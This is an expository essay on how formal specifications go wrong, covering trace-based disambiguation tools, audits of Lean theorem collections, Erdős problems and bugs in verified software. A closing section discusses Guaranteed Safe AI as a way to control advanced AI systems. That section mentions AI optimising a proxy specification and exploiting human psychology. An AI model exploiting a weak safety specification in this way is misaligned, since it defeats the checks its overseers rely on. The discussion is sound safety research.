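People who draw their own examples still have to think of the awkward case. A program can find it for them if it has two candidate formulas to compare. It searches for a distinguishing trace, which satisfies exactly one of the formulas, and asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. The answer rules out whichever formula forbids an acceptable trace or allows an unacceptable one.

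In the corridor example, the candidates could be the until formula, "(not corridor) until alarm_off", and the standing rule, "always (alarm on implies not corridor)". A trace that breaks only the standing rule must put the robot in the corridor while the alarm rings. It must also include an earlier state in which the alarm is silent, because the until formula requires the robot to stay out of the corridor until then. The shortest such trace therefore has two states.

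Exactly one trace breaks only the until formula: the alarm rings forever and the robot stays outside. The standing rule keeps the robot out whenever the alarm rings, so the until formula can fail only if the alarm never stops. As before, each state lists the alarm first and the robot second, and the last state repeats.

| Trace shown to the operator | Until formula | Standing rule | Likely answer |
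|---|---|---|---|
| off/out, on/in | satisfies | violates | Reject |
| on/out | violates | satisfies | Accept |

Either answer rules out the until formula. The operator doesn't need to know what "until" means in logic or wonder what happens when an alarm starts later, because the first trace shows this.

The method reveals only differences between the candidates. Both formulas allow a robot to dart into the corridor between two beeps, so no distinguishing trace for this pair will show that problem. It could appear if the program had a third candidate that keeps the robot out for one extra state after each ringing state:

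always (alarm on implies (not corridor and next not corridor))

The standing rule allows both of the following traces, and the third candidate forbids both.

| Trace | What happens | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| on/out, off/in | The alarm stops for good and the robot enters at once | Accept |
| on/out, off/in, on/out, off/out | The robot enters during a gap between beeps | Reject |

If the program shows only the first trace, the operator's answer rules out the more cautious formula, and the robot may dart between beeps. If it shows both traces, the answers rule out both formulas. The operator would then discover a conflict, because the robot can't tell at the moment of entry whether the alarm has stopped or paused. The result can depend on which trace the program shows and on whether it stops after one answer.

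### ARTEMIS and its simulated users

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, describe ARTEMIS, a system that uses distinguishing traces to choose among many candidates. A language model first splits a request into phrases and writes several versions of each in a restricted English with a fixed translation into LTL. The user checks that the phrases preserve everything in the request, then accepts or rejects short traces for each phrase.

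One of their examples requires an aircraft autopilot to "latch an autopilot pullup" when a sensor exceeds its limits. The rule could cover only the first time the sensor exceeds them or every time, which resembles the problem of the missing "always". The word "latch" also leaves open when the pullup starts and how long it lasts, and the system has nine candidates for the quoted phrase. The traces for this phrase show only whether the pullup is on, so the user can ignore the sensor and the pilot.

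ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so the user rules out about half of them by either accepting or rejecting it. Three answers are enough to choose among the nine candidates. LTLTalk, an earlier system that compares two candidates at a time, could need eight answers.

The evaluation used 218 requirements from five collections, covering a medical ventilator, aircraft, robots and other systems.

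| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Most traces needed for any one requirement | 11 with ARTEMIS, 93 with LTLTalk |
| Average reduction in the number of traces | 1.74 times fewer than LTLTalk |
| The same, for requirements with more than ten candidates | 2.52 times fewer |
| Average length of an ARTEMIS trace | 3.1 states |
| Requirements with no acceptable formula within 1,000 candidates | 14% |

A program, not a person, accepted or rejected each trace by checking it against a formula that an expert considered reasonable, so it never made a mistake. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so an acceptable one was always available. In real use, the 14% in the last row would be a problem, because even correct answers can't select a formula that isn't among the candidates.

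Human errors could matter even more. ARTEMIS discards a candidate after one conflicting answer, so a single mistake removes the right formula. If people made independent errors at the rates in *Little Tricky Logic* (about 3% of traces for researchers and 12% for students), researchers would get through 11 traces without a mistake 72% of the time, and students 25%. Most requirements need fewer traces, and people may judge a trace against their own wishes more reliably than against a formula. But if users need to check their answers again, the number of traces doesn't capture all their effort.

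### Real people judging examples

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested a similar method with people recruited online. Their tool, PICK, shows two examples at a time and normally discards a candidate only after two answers count against it. In early trials a single answer was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two answers reduced the share who did so by an average of 27%. This is direct evidence that people make a kind of mistake that ARTEMIS's simulated users never made.

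The best-controlled tests used regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and access-control policies, which state who may do what with a file or device. Some participants chose directly from a list of candidate expressions or policies. Others judged examples, with or without the list in view. Each condition had 50 people.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
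|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no candidate was correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples were more accurate on every task than people who chose from the list. On all tasks except the variable names and the servers, the difference was significant for at least one of the two example groups. The result for dates is less convincing, because the right outcome was to eliminate every candidate, which careless answers can also do. But careless answers would lower scores on the other six tasks, so they can't explain the general improvement.

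In a study of LTL, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the logic judged traces against three English sentences. The candidate formulas included every formula, right or wrong, that trained people had written for those sentences in two earlier studies. They ended with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people. Most of the advantage came from the sentence about a red light that is on in exactly one state, and the differences on the other two sentences were not significant.

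The comparison favours the newcomers, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, whereas the trained people had to write it. It shows that people who can't read LTL can use traces to choose a formula about as accurately as trained people write one unaided, but not how well the trained people would have done with traces. The newcomers still failed 44% of the time, despite judging a median of 8 to 13 examples per sentence.

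In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that people often label examples wrongly and that the labels may not capture what they want. They instead offer the user a few descriptions of high-level behaviour to choose from. For the corridor, the options might be "the rule covers only the first alarm" and "the rule covers every alarm". The English may again mislead the user, but they no longer have to work out the general rule from single cases.

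### What experience improves

Training most clearly helps people read the operators. In the later study by Greenman and colleagues, American students misjudged fewer traces after a lecture on LTL. Experienced researchers make even fewer errors, although people who find logic easy are also more likely to become researchers.

Training helps less with writing formulas. The same lecture barely reduced the students' errors, and even researchers make many. Someone who knows exactly what "always" means can still forget to write it, and a lesson on its meaning doesn't address that.

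The evidence that training helps people judge consequences is weak. More experienced users of Z made fewer reasoning errors, but their tasks involved one short rule at a time. In capture the flag, familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

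Their test was also too short to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. If every participant had the same 65% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give their scores out of ten a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is what the researchers observed. The capture-the-flag participants answered 30 questions each, so luck would have produced a standard deviation of only about nine points, but the actual one was 20. Some of them were therefore much better at the task than others, and training in formal methods explained little of the difference. A habit of looking for failures might explain more of it, but nobody measured that.

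Experience may also make people more confident without making their confidence a better guide to whether they are right, as it seemed to in capture the flag. In the later experiment, people with more experience of science and engineering were more confident both when they answered correctly (a correlation of 0.32) and when they answered wrongly (0.53). The difference between those correlations could be due to chance, but experienced people's confidence was not a sign that their answers were right.

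A team should therefore prefer trained people to write and explain specifications, but shouldn't rely on them to notice every bad consequence or to know when they have missed one. Distinguishing traces could help them, since even a confident expert who has forgotten the second alarm would see it in the trace. None of these studies compared trained people's judgements with and without such traces.

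## Do the errors survive expert review in real projects?

In formal mathematics, specialists check formal statements in their own field, with plenty of time and the English version beside the formula. Mathematicians who use Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. It can't check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant, so someone has to compare the theorem with the English. Audits of two widely used collections of Lean statements found many mismatches.

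### An audit of competition problems

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems from mathematics competitions that researchers use to test theorem-proving programs. Each problem has an English version and a formal one. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems could not be proved as written, in some cases because of a missing bracket or the wrong function from Lean's library.

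Many of the other mismatches made a problem easier. The Lean version might leave out part of the question, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the English also covered negative ones. Some of these changes look deliberate. A competition may ask contestants to find an answer, while the Lean version supplies the answer and requires only a proof that it is correct. The 300 corrections therefore don't measure how often people misunderstood Lean. The 16 unprovable statements, about 3% of the set, are clearer mistakes, and they had remained in a collection that dates from 2022.

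The simplifications made theorem-proving programs look better than they were. Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate each English problem into Lean and another try to prove the result. On the test half of the original collection, the best pair proved 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified versions were not counted. After the researchers made the English and Lean versions match, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

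They also checked an automated judge that other researchers had relied on, which compares a back-translation of the Lean with the original problem. When a translation program had up to 128 attempts at each problem, the judge approved a translation for about 97% of problems, but human reviewers agreed for only about 66%. With a single attempt, the judge was slightly stricter than the reviewers, approving 50% of translations in the test half compared with their 55%. The pattern reversed most likely because every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to approve a wrong translation. Ye and Yin's loop also resubmits formulas until a judge accepts one, though their judge accepted few wrong formulas.

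### Errors in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a larger collection, which Google DeepMind maintains and outside mathematicians contribute to. It contains 7,559 Lean statements with English versions, including 1,642 open research problems. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Maintainers of Lean's main library and other specialists also audited the initial set before its first release in May 2025. Even so, the project has corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics.

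| Source of the error | Example | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | A misplaced bracket | 9 |
| A number or operation in Lean differs from the familiar one | For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 | 103 |
| The writer misrepresents the English | A condition in the English is missing from the Lean | 140 |
| The English relies on a convention nobody states | "For all sufficiently large N" | 23 |
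| The problem changed as later papers repeated it | "Equal to" in place of "at most" | 15 |
| The original author wrote something unintended | A missing upper bound | 1 |

One definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero, so the coefficients of x + 1 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Because zero is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. A reader who knows what the phrase ordinarily means would probably not think of the zeros. The project now encourages contributors to prove small test statements for each new definition, and trying to prove that x + 1 qualifies would have exposed this error immediately.

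In another case, the English itself left out a condition. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether there is always a number in the first set and a number in the second whose sum is composite. The author meant this for large N, as mathematicians would assume, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets contain only the number 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The literal statement is therefore false, whatever the answer for large N.

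The 103 errors about numbers and operations resemble misconceptions about "until", because the writer knows what to express but misunderstands how part of the language behaves. The largest group includes dropped conditions and wrong choices between "for every" and "there exists", which could come from a wrong belief, a misleading sentence or a slip. In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the English was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation. The other 39 came from gaps or mistakes in the English. Checking that the Lean matches the English doesn't reveal such errors, so 39 is probably an undercount of those in the collection.

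At least one of the 291 corrections came from an internal draft, and most recent contributors use AI tools, although people wrote the early contributions by hand. The total is therefore not a count of human errors that reviewers missed. A later audit of 100 statements from a published release is better evidence, because all of them had passed review. It found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources, which *Formal Conjectures* treats as a minimum.

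| Effect of the error | Statements out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A slightly different problem, at least as hard as the intended one | 7 |
| No proof possible as written | 4 |
| A weaker claim than the intended one | 3 |

Errors do survive expert review, though most of those in this sample would not let a false claim of success through. The sample left out open problems and included 43 simple test and supporting statements, so the error rate for research problems may be higher. The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about sequences of whole numbers carry less risk because they use elementary operations and don't rest on long chains of library definitions.

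### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving program built by the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 in Lean. That version was easier than the one Erdős and three colleagues had published in 1996.

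The problem concerns sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists of powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49, 343 and so on. In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers from these lists, using each entry at most once. The same question applies to any set of bases for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

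Brown's criterion settles this. If the entries are in increasing order and each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries.

| Next entry | Sum of earlier entries | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 16 | 26 | 27 |

The condition on the bases guarantees this continues. For any entry x, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

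The short proof depends on the three 1s in the lists, which the harder 1996 version excludes. That version also requires that the bases share no common factor. Without the 1s, the first entry is 3, which already exceeds the limit of 1. No entries add up to 5 or 6, and the criterion no longer shows that every large number can be made.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem, and it found the proof within hours. The Lean statement also added an unintended condition, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof did not use it.

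Bloom confirmed in Nguyễn's (2025) discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that the program had proved a problem Erdős had posed, in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy question. Either way, a translation of the Lean statement back into English would have matched his 1997 wording and revealed no error.

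### Why an easy proof exposes an error

A theorem-proving program works only from the formal statement. A mathematician who knows the intended problem may read a missing condition into that statement without noticing. An unexpectedly short proof shows the mathematician that the stated problem differs from the one they assumed.

A quick proof can be strong evidence that a statement contains an error. To use invented numbers, suppose that 3% of the statements in a collection of open problems are accidentally too weak, and that a program can quickly prove half of those but only 0.5% of the others. Among 10,000 statements, it would quickly prove 150 weak ones and about 49 others. About three in four quick proofs would then reveal an error, even though only 3% of the statements were too weak.

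A surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but the statement may turn out to be right. In the thread about problem 124, Kevin Buzzard noted how short the proof was and asked for someone to confirm the statement before people got excited. He argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have short proofs, citing a theorem of logic about statements with very long proofs. James Hanson replied that this theorem doesn't show that mathematically interesting statements need long proofs, although he also thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the problem down wrongly. Bloom gave another reason not to assume a mistake, which is that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried it.

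Two other Erdős problems are clearer examples. The mathematician John Carlos Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formalization. In problem 728, the error was in the English source. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than a fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a fixed multiple of log n.

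As written, the problem has an easy solution, which is to set both a and b equal to n. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. The repaired statement rules out this choice for large n by adding an upper limit, so that a + b can exceed n only by about log n. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) reports that Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later produced a Lean proof of a result with a gap of this logarithmic size. Sothanaphan calls #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

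The maintainers of Formal Conjectures now use this method routinely. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and other programs try to prove and disprove the statements, and most of the results that people inspect reveal errors. A disproof can reveal an error just as an easy proof can, since a false special case often means that a definition is wrong. But neither will expose a wrong statement that is as hard as the intended one, and seven of the 14 errors in the audit were at least that hard.

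*Formal Conjectures* also reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, uses the collection's existing statement with only minor technical changes. Recording a statement before anyone has a proof prevents the prover's developers from adjusting the statement to fit their proof, but it doesn't show that the statement was correct.

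### Verified software that still failed

Software engineers also prove theorems about their systems, and although they rarely have a famous open problem for judging how hard a proof should be, they can run the finished system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Each came with a machine-checked proof. Through testing and code review, the researchers found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some could crash servers or make them return incorrect results.

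| Where the bugs lay | What can go wrong | Could a perfect reader of the specification find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | It promises too little or too much | Yes |
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and operating system | It breaks an assumption that the proof relies on | Not from the specification alone |
| Auxiliary tools, such as those that run the proof checker | They report success when the check has failed | No |

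Only bugs in the first row are misspecifications in the sense used here. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of whether a specification guarantees that a request takes effect at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank to transfer £100 and the network delivers the message twice. If the specification requires a correct reply to every message but doesn't forbid repeating a transfer, a system that moves £200 can satisfy it. An English version such as "the server carries out every transfer request" would sound fine to most readers.

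Bugs in the other two rows would remain even if everyone understood the specification perfectly, so not all 16 are evidence that experts misread formal languages. The bugs do show that reviewers have to check more than the formula, because a proof also depends on assumptions about the code and tools around it.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs for more than eight months and found none in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. Their paper contrasts this result with the protocol bugs found in unverified systems. Faria (2017) stressed the result in the thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* on a system safety mailing list. Jones (2017) objected in the same thread that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers have checked in other ways at the same cost. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that proof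 is the best use of the effort, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the remaining bugs were.

### Specifications for proving AI systems safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using formal guarantees to control advanced AI systems. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. If the specification permits a harmful effect, a system that causes it can still pass verification.

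They rank possible sources of the specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Where the specification comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There isn't one |
| 1 | A pool of people judges whether the system is safe |
| 2 | People write it in English and an AI system interprets it in ways nobody can inspect |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
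| 4 | People write it in logic, with neural networks that have learned what some human concepts refer to |
| 5 | AI systems write it in parts and people audit every part |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | It encodes everything people might want, in every context |

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already write specifications at the easier end of this range, for example to keep a drone within a safe region. They acknowledge that other specifications are harder to write. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A simpler substitute might track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for the substitute. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain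 reliable. Learning a specification from human behaviour is also difficult, because even unlimited data may fit several different sets of preferences.

The evidence from Lean bears most directly on level 5, where the safety of the whole depends on people auditing each part. In the Formal Conjectures audit, 3 of 100 reviewed statements were weaker than intended, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety rule. If each part of a specification had a 3% chance of being too weak and the errors were independent, a specification with 20 parts would have a 46% chance of containing at least one such error. The sample is small, and a safety rule for a power grid differs from a theorem in number theory. But the Lean reviewers had the advantage of working with exactly defined terms, and words like "harm" have no exact definition.

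Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make the task easier by criticising proposed specifications and producing cases where two candidates differ. The experiments in which people chose regular expressions and access policies by judging examples give this idea some support, though the participants still made many mistakes.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, by Dickson, argues that formal guarantees of AI safety are unrealistic in the near term. Most of the argument concerns the model of the world. Proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system can be no better than the model behind it. Dickson argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model, that the necessary data about starting conditions don't exist, and that AI capable of overcoming these problems would come too late. People would also need to inspect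 a machine continually to know that it was the one described in the proof.

Dickson uses the Perseverance Mars lander to distinguish a correct program from a successful mission, much as the study of distributed systems distinguishes the proved part from everything around it. Engineers used a verification tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software never failed.

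The specification comes up less often, but Dickson doubts that anyone could define some kinds of harm. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so a rule against false images would not prevent this kind of misinformation. A rule against misleading images would need to define "misleading", and without an accepted definition, it isn't clear what a correct formula would be.

Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers these and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann writes that a model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that a monitor could switch to a backup system when reality departs from the model. Ammann also argues that a safety specification need not capture everything people want. It can instead define states the system must avoid, while other rules describe the useful work. For the corridor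 robot, "always not corridor" would be such a specification. It is much harder to misread than a formula with "until", and it forbids every dangerous entry, but it would also stop the robot from ever delivering a parcel through the corridor.

A dispute about DNA synthesis shows how hard it is to choose a cautious substitute. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a whole human body. Ammann replies that it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This rule is stricter than necessary, and Ammann accepts that it would block some useful gene therapies. But Dickson had also mentioned that someone could do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a human cell, which a rule about viruses entering cells unaided would not cover. The rule may be a good specification of "this virus can't infect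 people", but a reader could easily mistake it for a specification of "this sequence is harmless".

Some critics doubt that Guaranteed Safe AI applies to the systems that matter most. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology. Ammann already concedes in the post that the approach is a poor fit for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain to specify. She recommends it for well-understood areas such as electrical grids, supply chains and verified software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

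Ammann's strongest answer about specifications is that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intent and specification, but a formal specification is at least explicit, so many people can audit it. Explicit rules do make an audit possible, but mathematicians also had explicit statements and found some of the worst errors only because a proof was suspiciously easy. An engineer who expects an AI system to be safe has no reason to be suspicious when the proof succeeds.

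Engineers could get a similar warning by collecting designs that everyone agrees are unacceptable and checking each one against the specification. For the corridor, the collection would include a robot that silences the alarm during a fire. If that robot passes verification, the specification is too weak, or its basic facts leave out something that matters.
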